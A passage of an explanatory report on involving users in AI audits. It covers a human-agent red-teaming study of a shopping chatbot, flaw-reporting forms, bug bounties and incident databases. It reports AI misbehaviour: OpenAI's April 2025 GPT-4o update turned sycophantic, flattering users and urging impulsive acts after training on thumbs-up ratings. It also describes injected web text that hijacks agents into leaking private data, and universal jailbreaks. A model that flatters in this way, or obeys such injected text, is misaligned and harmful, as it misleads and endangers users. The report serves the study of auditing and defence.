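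The research team agreed that the output was harmful in 19 of the 20 reports and found the reasoning compelling in 18, but the team had also taught the lesson, so someone else should have judged the reports. Fifteen of the 17 teenagers also had some computing experience. One participant went beyond the lesson by arguing, after comparing portraits of a "genius person" and a "dumb person", that the generator shouldn't draw a "dumb person" at all. A form limited to questions about improving the images could easily miss this challenge to the system's purpose.

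### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

An AI agent can tailor its suggestions to each tester, whereas examples are fixed. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) added agents to a process based on WeAudit's and called the result Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. They worked with three industry practitioners, in 15 meetings over four months, to decide how to divide the work between people and agents, and built a version for testing a shopping chatbot that recommends products.

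| Activity | What the AI agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Suggests test messages, each with a reason | Choose, edit or ignore them |
| Inspect | Nothing | Read the assistant's reply and decide whether to continue |
| Reflect | Flags possible failures and rates their severity | Confirm or dismiss each flag |
| Report | Drafts the report | Edit and submit it |
| Synthesise | Groups finished reports by test strategy, type of failure and product | Don't check each grouping |
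| Review | Nothing | Decide which failures matter |

In a test of the design, 71 students at an American university each tried to make the shopping assistant fail, spending 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without. About half had the agents first, which reduces the chance that practice alone explains any difference between the two conditions. Most of the students had never done red teaming. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the student's final judgement was that the assistant had failed.

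The average success rate rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35 had no success either way, which is understandable with only about four attempts per 12-minute session. With help, the average student also tried 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5. As a group, though, the students covered every strategy and every type of failure even without the agents, so the extra breadth would matter more in an audit with five testers than in one with 71.

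Some of the rise may come from how students judged the replies. One agent, the Detector, showed students an assessment of whether the assistant had failed, and it flagged 275 of the 310 attempts in the assisted session. If the attacks were no better than before, but the Detector led students to count one in ten harmless replies as a failure, the success rate would still rise from 4% to nearly 14%. Students without the Detector may also have overlooked real failures, as some of them suspected.

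Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time without the agents and 12.9% with them. The agents' suggestions did somewhat better, at 19.1%, but that difference could be chance. So most of the improvement appears even where students didn't use the suggested wording. They may have learned from suggestions they had seen, or they may have judged the replies more harshly because they could see the Detector's opinion. Students who chose to write their own messages may also have been more skilled. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

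Students seldom changed what the agents gave them. When the Detector flagged a failure, they recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time and the same severity 81% of the time. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The assisted reports were longer, with a median of 52 words instead of 16, but one student admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it".

Students did not defer to the Detector completely. They counted only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts as successes, so at least 224 of the Detector's 275 flags did not lead to one. They kept its labels far more readily than they accepted that an attack had worked. Those labels go into the record, which creates a different problem. Students rated 133 assisted attempts as high or critical in severity, including at least 82 they hadn't counted as successful. Perhaps they were rating how bad the harm would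 have been. A manager who sorted the results by severity would need to know that.

A better design would ask testers for their own verdict and a one-sentence reason before showing them the Detector's verdict. An auditor could also slip in a few flags that are known to be wrong and count how many the testers confirm. If they confirm most of them, their approval of the other reports is weak evidence that those reports are correct.

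### What practitioners needed from the results

Four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online commerce then examined the students' results on a dashboard. They agreed that they needed an overview but disagreed about where to start. One started with the largest category of failures, another with the most severe. A third looked first for privacy, fairness and policy problems, which her team would escalate even if they were rare. A single ranking would have suited some of them badly.

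Practitioners also wanted to know how much testing lay behind each result. Five failures in six attempts call for a different response from five in 600, and the dashboard helps by keeping the attempts that did not produce a failure. It also shows both judgements where a student and the Detector disagreed. Practitioners wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair, which requires a record of the whole conversation and the version of every system involved.

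The agents also needed checking. Practitioners asked when the suggested strategies had last been updated and whether the suggestions were becoming repetitive. One said that their job was no longer necessarily to do the red teaming but "to manage the red teaming agents". This oversight adds work, and a small organisation that adopts agents because it has no experts may also have nobody who can tell when they are out of date.

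### Simulated participants

An agent that can suggest what a worried shopper might type could also play the shopper, replacing the human tester. Simulated participants are cheap and available in any number, and using them spares people the distress that red teaming caused the South Korean graduates. *BlossomPsy* (2026), a study of an AI system for personality tests, used simulated participants to cover more personality types than its human volunteers could and to check that the system worked with all of them. It kept people as its main point of reference.

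Objectors argue that a language model has no experience of its own to draw on. Told to answer as a 70-year-old heart patient who lives alone, it might well mention a missed bus. It couldn't report that this hospital's score often appears after the patient has gone home on a Friday, because nobody has written that down. A model's idea of a group may also be a stereotype. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which examines how researchers validate such simulations, lists a comparison between 3,200 people from 16 identity groups and models told to answer as members of those groups. According to the comparison's title, models used this way can "misportray and flatten identity groups". Flattening is a particular problem for an audit because auditors need to hear from unusual patients as well as typical ones.

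The same paper also lists some positive evidence. In one experiment, researchers measured how well people led teams of AI agents and then how well they led teams of humans. The two scores had a correlation of 0.81, so how well someone led AI agents was a good predictor of how well they would lead humans. But the leaders were people in both cases, and the researchers needed human teams to establish that the AI teams were a good substitute.

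Simulation did worse in a smaller test. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) studied algorithms that learn a person's preferred writing style over repeated interactions, comparing results from 30 people with those from GPT-4o playing the participants. GPT-4o showed signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating people accurately. The human participants showed signs of bias too, and Gröner and Chiou present the work as a case study rather than a general verdict. GPT-4o is well behind current models, which may imitate people better.

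Simulated testers that imitate users more accurately would still share blind spots. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can't recognise a certain harm at all. Simulated testers based on that model then have at most a 70% chance of finding the harm, no matter how many there are. Park and colleagues' system carries some of this risk, because its auditing agents and the shopping assistant both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Using agents from a different company would help, though models trained on much the same text may still miss the same things.

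Human testers aren't automatically a good standard of comparison either. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, a 2026 study, found that some researchers hired crowdworkers to check their red-teaming results while others asked students or colleagues, with no common standard for the choice. If a simulation matches 30 students, that doesn't show it would match heart patients.

Much of the dispute goes away once an auditor separates evidence about the system from evidence about people. If a simulated patient gets a medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the failure is real, and a pharmacist can confirm it whoever typed the question. But if the simulated patient calls the chatbot's explanation clear and respectful, the auditor has learned only what a model writes when asked to play a patient. For the hospital, simulated records could test thousands of combinations of age, illness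 and district in an afternoon, but the auditor would have to ask the people who got the leaflet whether it was an acceptable substitute for a nurse's visit.

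## Complaints, ratings and flaw reports after release

Auditors can interview the people who got the leaflet only while an audit is under way. For the rest of the year the hospital depends on patients, relatives and staff to come forward, and they need somewhere to go. A feedback channel is a standing route for reporting problems with a system in use. The common kinds reach different people and record different things:

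| Channel | Who can use it | What it records | Who receives it | How an audit can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating button | People using the system | Approval or disapproval, sometimes with the conversation | The developer | A jump in bad ratings after an update is a reason to test it |
| Complaint line | Anyone, including people who never see the system | What happened, in the person's own words | The deployer, a regulator or an ombudsman | Leads the auditor to decision subjects and to cases worth reconstructing |
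| Flaw-report form | In practice, mostly researchers and expert users | The system, its version, the fault and how to repeat it | The developer or a coordinating body | Gives the auditor a test to rerun |
| Paid bounty | Registered testers, sometimes by invitation | A working demonstration of a fault the company has asked for | The developer, often through a bounty platform | Shows how one safeguard holds up against skilled attackers |
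| Public incident database | Anyone can read it, and some accept submissions | Published accounts of harm | The database's editors, then the public | Supplies past failures to check for during scoping |

Rating buttons take users the least effort, but an auditor can't tell from a thumbs-down whether an answer was dangerous or just too long. Ratings can also mislead developers, as they misled OpenAI before it released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. For the readmission score, only staff could use a rating button, because patients have no screen where it could appear.

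Reports are most useful to an auditor when they are analyzed together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. VAERS collects reports of ill effects after vaccination and is used to find those reported unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the raised risk was limited to younger men, which was possible because the reports recorded age and sex.

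Who runs the channel also matters. A developer can fix the fault, but can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organisation can apply pressure, but it knows little beyond what people send in, and it may run out of money. FairFare, an outside project that gathered ride-hailing drivers' pay records, produced statistics that helped drivers organise and led to legislation. A hospital that buys an AI product can't rewrite it, but can warn its staff and press the supplier for a repair. One hospital system collected clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments, along with their corrections to its text.

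### One complaint, from phone call to reply

Suppose the daughter of the man who stayed in bed rings the hospital's complaint line and says that he came home in March, got worse and never had a visit. The person who answers should ask for his name, the date he went home, what happened afterwards, confirmation that he is happy for her to speak for him, and how to reach her. They shouldn't ask which AI system she is complaining about, because she doesn't know that there is one.

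Triage means sorting reports by validity, severity and who should handle them. The complaints office needs a list of the hospital's automated systems and the decisions each one informs. Without that list, the office would mistake this complaint for a staffing problem and send it to the nursing manager. New York City's complaint routing for automated hiring tools failed at a similar point. The office also has to find out whether the problem is still happening, because a complaint about a score the hospital still uses to choose visits is more urgent than one about a retired system.

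An engineer can use the March version of the score and the father's original record to confirm that the father lost his visit because of the wrong "lives alone" entry. To investigate a chatbot complaint, the engineer would need different information, such as the full conversation, the model's version and whether the person used the company's website or another firm's app. The engineer would also have to run the conversation many times, because the same question can produce different answers.

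The auditor then has to find out how many other people the fault affected. Suppose 400 patients went home that quarter with the box at its default. The auditor phones 80 of them, chosen at random, and the engineer corrects their records and recalculates their scores. Eight of the 80 would have crossed the cut-off of 60. That suggests about 40 missed visits among the 400, though with a sample this small the true number could be from about 18 to 75.

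The hospital should reply to the daughter by a date it gave her at the start. The reply should tell her that a score helped decide who got a visit and that her father's record contained an error, and explain what the hospital is doing about it. It shouldn't promise too much, because forty more visits a quarter is about three a week and the nurses already have no spare time. Her answer is useful too. If she says that her father couldn't have come to the door for a nurse anyway, the hospital learns that the repair won't help patients like him.

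### FLARE-AI and the length of a form

The daughter had one obvious number to call. Someone who finds a fault in a general-purpose model may have a dozen places to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and identified five problems:

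- Many researchers didn't know that the channels existed, or what would happen to a report once they sent it.
- Each system accepts different kinds of fault and sorts them into different categories.
- Forms often leave out details that the recipient needs, such as the model's version and how the person reached it.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so whoever finds a fault in several companies' models has to notify each company.
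- Few systems explain what to do about sexual images of children, where sending the evidence may itself be a crime.

The forms vary enormously in length:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd, a bounty platform | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne, another bounty platform | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI vulnerability form | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 |
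| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 |

People who file reports wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put others off, while people who receive them wanted enough detail to find the fault and send it to the right team. A report that only names "ChatGPT" may be useless to an engineer, but a form with 53 fields will mostly attract professional reporters of flaws.

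Longpre and colleagues built a form intended to satisfy both groups. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the third stops the normal process and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

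Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes three companies' chatbots reveal text from a user's private files. She answers that nobody has been harmed yet but an attacker could use it, so the FLARE-AI form asks about the attack and skips the questions about injuries. After she names the three models, the form suggests sending the report to their developers and to CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates repairs when a flaw affects several suppliers. She can change the list before sending. FLARE-AI puts her answers into a standard, machine-readable file and delivers it through each recipient's own system or official email address. It keeps no copy by default, and she can also download the report and send it herself.

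Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing wording and missing options. But the 49 experts consulted came from developers, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, with no separate group for ordinary users or decision subjects. The form now lets people answer "unknown" when it asks which system was involved, which helps someone who knows that AI played a part, but the daughter would have had no reason to open the form.

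### What the major laboratories will pay for

OpenAI runs two bug bounty programs. The older one covers security and rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026), and the teams running the two programs can pass reports to each other. The new program covers, for example, text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would still hijack about 100 of every 1,000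 agents that read the page.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is narrower. It offers accepted applicants up to $35,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of prohibited questions, in this case about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal a flaw even after Anthropic has fixed it, so an outside auditor can't simply ask them what they found. Anthropic also opened a public bounty for security flaws in May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*.

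Google started a dedicated reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and "alignment issues", which Google treats as content problems. Google wants people to report these from within the product and include details of the model and context, according to *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

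These are mostly programmes for people who can attack software. Someone who noticed that a chatbot gave older patients worse advice would have trouble claiming a reward from any of them, and would probably press a feedback button instead. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 companies that sell or use AI, though the researchers may have missed some. Another seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor, for example, listed attacks on its AI systems as "ineligible".

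An open channel can also fail because it attracts too many reports. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, describes a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, says these submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, says that GitHub, which hosts software projects, had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme that summer after a similar surge.

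If 1,000 reports arrive, each takes 15 minutes to triage and 5% are valid, reviewers spend 250 hours finding 50 real faults. A company can reasonably require a bounty hunter to supply a working demonstration, but it can't ask that of a patient. Complaints from affected people therefore need a separate queue, with staff who know how to investigate an incomplete account.

### Two reports for a hundred harms

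Most systems that make decisions about people receive too few reports. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and harms 1% of the people concerned, or 100 people. If 2% of those harmed report it, the company receives two reports. A manager who divides two by 10,000 gets a harm rate of 0.02%, which is 50 times too low.

The number of complaints is also too small to alert the company to harm reliably. If 100 people are harmed each month and each has a 2% chance of complaining, the company will receive no complaints in about 13% of months. If the number of people harmed doubled to 200, the expected number of complaints would rise from two to four, but the company would still receive two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time.

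A group that was harmed less can file more complaints. Suppose a system harms 50 people in a wealthy district, where 8% of them complain, and 150 in a poorer district, where 2% do. The company gets four complaints from the first district and three from the second. Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that different groups report at different rates. Statistical methods can estimate or correct for these differences, but they depend on assumptions about how much the rates vary, so it is better to collect some evidence from people who did not complain.

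An auditor can estimate the number of harms by reviewing a random sample of decisions. If the auditor examines 500 of the month's 10,000 decisions and finds five harms, the best estimate is 100 harms a month, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 230. Reviewing 2,000 and finding 20 narrows the range to about 60 to 155. Comparing the estimate with the two complaints suggests that only around 2% of harmed people complain. Repeating the review in each district would show whether that rate varies.

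A survey is better for finding harms that the hospital's files don't record, such as illness at home. The auditor should ask everyone in the sample what happened after they went home, not just whether they have a complaint. The auditor should also follow up with people who don't respond, because some may be too ill to answer the phone. For a chatbot, the developer can examine conversations that nobody reported. Anthropic's Clio system groups conversations with Claude models to show how people use them, though a conversation may not show what the user did next.

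A low reporting rate also makes complaint totals a bad target for managers. If the hospital prints a phone number on every leaflet and the reporting rate rises from 2% to 20%, complaints rise from 2 to 20 a month while the harm stays the same. An auditor should treat such a rise as a sign of better reporting until a sample shows that the service has got worse.

### Harms that nobody connects to AI

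People can't report an AI failure if they don't know that AI was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, create a record that survives and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of all harms passed each filter, fewer than 2% would get through all six.

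The simplest remedy is to tell people, perhaps in the leaflet, that a computer score helped decide who gets a visit, and to give them a number to call. The hospital can also ask about outcomes in its routine follow-up calls and match the answers to its logs, which doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system.

Incident databases are strongly biased towards events that make the news. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, records cases in which an AI system was implicated in harm or nearly caused it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the database also records "variants", which resemble an earlier incident in their causes and harms, and "issues", harms that people fear but haven't yet seen. An auditor of a hospital score could search it for failures of similar tools. Finding none would mean little, because such databases miss unreported incidents and give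 too much weight to large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three of these databases. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit, rather than from a child. According to the study, slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a single event to report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect much fuller data about their own systems. An auditor should therefore use a public database to decide what to look for, then ask the company for its own records.

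Social media has a similar bias. In April 2025, users' posts helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the flattering ChatGPT update within about a week. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts worked as a rough count of how many people had the problem, which was also funny and easy to demonstrate. Reddit threads from around the same time described severe mental health crises linked to long conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not get as quick a response. Those cases were probably also harder to fix, so the comparison doesn't prove that publicity caused the faster response.

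### Duplicates, campaigns and fear of retaliation

Auditors need to distinguish repeated reports of one event from reports of separate events that share a fault. If 40 people report one patient's story after seeing it on the news, the auditor has only one case, whereas 40 patients reporting their own missed visits show a pattern. The auditor could miss that pattern if a clerk closed 39 of the reports as duplicates. Public totals can also hide the difference, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that counts of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act may include several users reporting the same incident. The safest practice is to link related reports and keep each one, with its own date and circumstances. Exact matching isn't enough to find them, since security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-copies with slightly different prompts could flood a system.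 They suggested software that compares meaning.

People can also manipulate a reporting channel. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd posts hostile reviews together. A rival company could do this to the readmission score, or the score's maker could send the hospital large numbers of favourable reports. Checking a random sample of reports against discharge records would expose invented patients. But complaints that arrive together may still be valid, because a heart charity, for example, could have encouraged 30 real patients to complain in the same week.

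Checks like these require information that reporters may not want to give. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports. A nurse might fear for her job if she criticises a tool her manager bought, and a patient might worry about getting worse care. But an anonymous complaint that "the score missed my father" is almost impossible to reproduce. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help. A hospital could go further by having an independent office hold the names and pass only the necessary records to the investigator. A case number would let the reporter ask what happened. In a small ward even the date of a shift may identify a nurse, so the office should also check whether the records could identify the reporter before passing them on.

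## Turning conflicting input into findings and decisions

After an office has linked related reports and separated the urgent ones from the trivial, an auditor may still have accounts that contradict each other.

Suppose the company behind the readmission score adds a language model that writes a message to each patient who goes home. About 800 patients a month score too low for a visit. Their messages say their risk is low and somebody at home should keep an eye on them. In the first month the hospital receives 12 complaints. Five are about a single message that a patient's niece posted on Facebook, so the complaints cover eight messages.

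An engineer feeds each of the eight patients' records back into the model 20 times. The line about somebody at home appears in most runs for six patients, but never for the other two. The auditor lists those two reports as unconfirmed rather than false, because wording that appears one time in 50 has about a two in three chance of not appearing in 20 runs. Nearly all the messages in a random sample from the month contain the line. The heart specialist, who judges the severity, says a patient who waits a day before calling for help could die.

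The auditor then asks 100 of the patients, chosen at random, whether the message would make them slower to ring. Eight of the ten who live alone say yes, and none of the other 90 do. The auditor records everyone's reasons, including those of the two who live alone but say no. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is a finding, make someone responsible for the correction and reply to the people who took part. Deciding is the hardest part, because the same 100 answers can support opposite conclusions.

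### What an average hides

Of the 100 patients, 8% see a harm, but the rate is 80% among those who live alone. If those eight patients had rated the message 1 out of 5 and everyone else had rated it 5, the average would have been 4.7. A manager who saw only that average would probably conclude that the software company had done well.

With only ten people in the group, the true rate among patients who live alone could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. But the sample is large enough to show that the groups differ. If living alone made no difference, the chance that all eight objectors would come from those ten people would be less than one in a billion. If a tenth of the 800 patients live alone, the message discourages between 35 and 78 people a month from ringing.

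The verdict depends on how the auditor combines the answers:

| Method | Verdict on the message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable, by 92 to 8 | A small group always loses |
| Results for each group | Harmful to people who live alone | The auditor has to pick the right groups and recruit enough people from each |
| Deliberation | Probably to reword the line | Confident speakers can sway the rest |
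| Severity threshold | Harmful, because a delayed call could be fatal | Somebody has to define "severe" |

A majority vote is reasonable when a choice affects everyone in much the same way, such as print size, but it is a bad way to detect harm to a minority. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, the 2022 interview study of 12 practitioners, one participant pointed out that ordinary crowdsourcing discards the person who keeps contradicting everyone else. In an audit, that person may be the only one who noticed the problem. Another participant thought a few reports of harm could outweigh a hundred favourable ones.

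Reporting results by group can also mislead. An auditor who divides the same 100 people in enough ways will probably find a gap between groups by chance, as with repeated image comparisons in WeAudit. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the answers and check any unexpected gap on new people.

Deliberation can show why people disagree, whereas counting shows only how much. The two people who weren't put off might each have a neighbour who visits every morning. The other eight might say that the line about somebody at home made them feel the hospital had forgotten them, which would suggest rewording it. Jackson and colleagues argue that good auditors bring out conflicts between values as well as detecting errors. Here, some patients might want a daily check-in call while others would resent it. To limit the influence of confident speakers, the auditor can collect private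 answers before and after the discussion. Online discussion, such as the forum step in WeAudit, needs the same precaution.

A severity threshold sets a level of harm at which one confirmed case is enough to require action. If the model told a single patient to stop taking a blood thinner, the hospital should switch it off, however many other patients liked their messages. For less extreme problems, group results are usually the best starting point, followed by deliberation to explain them.

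### IndieLabel and predicted opinions

Group results still average over the people in each group. An audit can also compare a system with one person's judgement, but few people will read thousands of outputs. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this in *End-User Audits* with a tool called IndieLabel. They tested it on Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. Publishers such as The New York Times have used Perspective API to pick out comments for a moderator to check.

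Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. A user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments span the whole scale, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a small model of that user's opinions and predicts how they would rate a much larger set. The user picks a topic, and a chart shows where Perspective API's ratings match or differ from the predicted ones. The user reads examples, selects some as evidence and explains what is wrong with them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

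The predictions come from collaborative filtering, the technique shops use to recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes. Lam and colleagues applied it to a version of Perspective API's training data that keeps each annotator's ratings separate instead of averaging them. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two annotators, Ann and Ben. A user's 20 ratings are much closer to Ann's, so the tool gives Ann's opinion a weight of 0.75 and Ben's 0.25. If Ann rated another comment 5 and Ben rated it 1, the user's predicted rating is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. If Perspective API treats that comment as harmless, the tool shows it to the user as a likely disagreement.

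Seventeen people without technical training tried IndieLabel. They found some problems that expert audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. The audited system was too lenient on veiled hate that reinforces stigma, and too strict on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all. Averaging their ratings would have hidden a choice that the developer has to make openly.

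The tool could attribute opinions to people who never expressed them. If each of the 17 had rated 20 comments and the tool had predicted ratings for 2,000 more, 99% of the opinions attributed to them would be predictions. Even fairly accurate predictions can produce mostly false disagreements. Suppose a user disagrees with the system about 50 of 1,000 comments, and the tool mispredicts the user's view 10% of the time. It would correctly show 45 of the 50 disagreements but add 95 false ones from the other 950 comments, so only about a third of the disagreements on the chart would be real.

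IndieLabel partly guards against this by having the user read and select the examples that go into the report. Totals taken from the chart don't get that check, so a report should state how many comments the user actually judged. The predictions are probably least accurate for people whose views differ from those of every past annotator, and an audit may most need to hear from those people.

The tool later became available to the public. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, describes how users can send their reports directly to a public database of AI vulnerabilities. A newer project, *MonitrLLM* (2026), collects people's real conversations with language models instead of relying on predicted opinions. It treats a user's purpose, and whether the user thought the conversation succeeded, as central evidence rather than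 optional feedback. Analysts can then divide the results by a community's own accounts of success and failure.

### Why companies struggle to act on what users find

All 12 practitioners in the 2022 interviews said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and colleagues. One said the company culture was to "believe more in the numbers". Another had brought developers what they called a complex story about marginalised users, but the developers wanted to know what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad. The product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". For the hospital's message, that percentage would have been 8%.

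However, five practitioners collected direct quotations from users to win arguments inside their companies, and one found that accounts of bad experiences persuaded business managers more than graphs did. An auditor can present both kinds of evidence, such as the 80% rate for people who live alone and one patient's reason for not ringing.

Volume was another problem. A team can summarise thousands of ordinary labels with a few statistics, but one practitioner didn't know how to find the most valuable information in thousands of written reports. Eight of the 12 practitioners said that companies would put some users' problems ahead of others'. One admitted that if a large group at a major research institute and a single user at a community college both raised concerns, the business team would have to put the institute first. Another described a vicious circle in which data scientists wouldn't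 approve studies with marginalised communities without large-scale evidence, but there was little evidence because the company had never treated those communities as users.

Six practitioners also worried about publicity. One team had watched users hunt for the worst possible output and post it on social media instead of reporting it to the company. This harms the company, but users often have no other leverage.

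All 12 practitioners worked in the United States, most of them at large companies, and all cared about fixing harmful behaviour. Teams that care less probably do worse. The review of 161 practitioner studies noted that some companies have since begun to use users' incident reports in formal audits. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* still describes practitioners as relying on crowdwork platforms for user audits, which may not give the best results, but it bases this on earlier research rather than its own survey of companies. The clearest recent evidence of decision-makers favouring numbers over people's judgement comes from OpenAI.

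### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

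Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly raised it, and none of the tests required for a release measured it.

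OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

An A/B test can easily miss a harm like this. Suppose 2% of users are in crisis, and the new version lowers their share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 40% while raising everyone else's from 80% to 84%. The overall share still rises to just over 83%. The real harm may have been even harder to detect, because people in crisis may well give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees with them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term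 satisfaction.

The testers' comments weren't yet a finding either, because "slightly off" is too vague for an engineer to know what to look for. A reviewer could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, then written 50 prompts in which a user proposes a plainly bad plan and counted how often the old and new versions praised it. That would have taken far less time than the repair and given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

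OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance, which must have made it harder for users to connect what they were seeing with a change in the model.

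This was an internal review, not an independent audit. OpenAI chose the tests, made the decision and wrote the account, and it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. The account is unusually frank, but it covers only one update and omits the A/B test figures and the number of testers who objected. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The April update can't have caused those conversations, so withdrawing it may not have fixed whatever did.

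### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Unlike OpenAI's testers, who doubted one version of a product, an advisory council in Amsterdam objected to a system's existence. The city had developed the system, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine for errors or fraud. An investigation can involve bank statements and unannounced home visits, and according to a city adviser's figures, more than half find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of faulty applications.

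The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved. The Participation Council did not. Its 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates, and the city first presented the plan to them in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop. Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections:

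- Variables such as year of birth would build discrimination into the system.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when few applications were irregular. The council's letter put fraud at around 3%, so the city would be scoring 100 people to find about three.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

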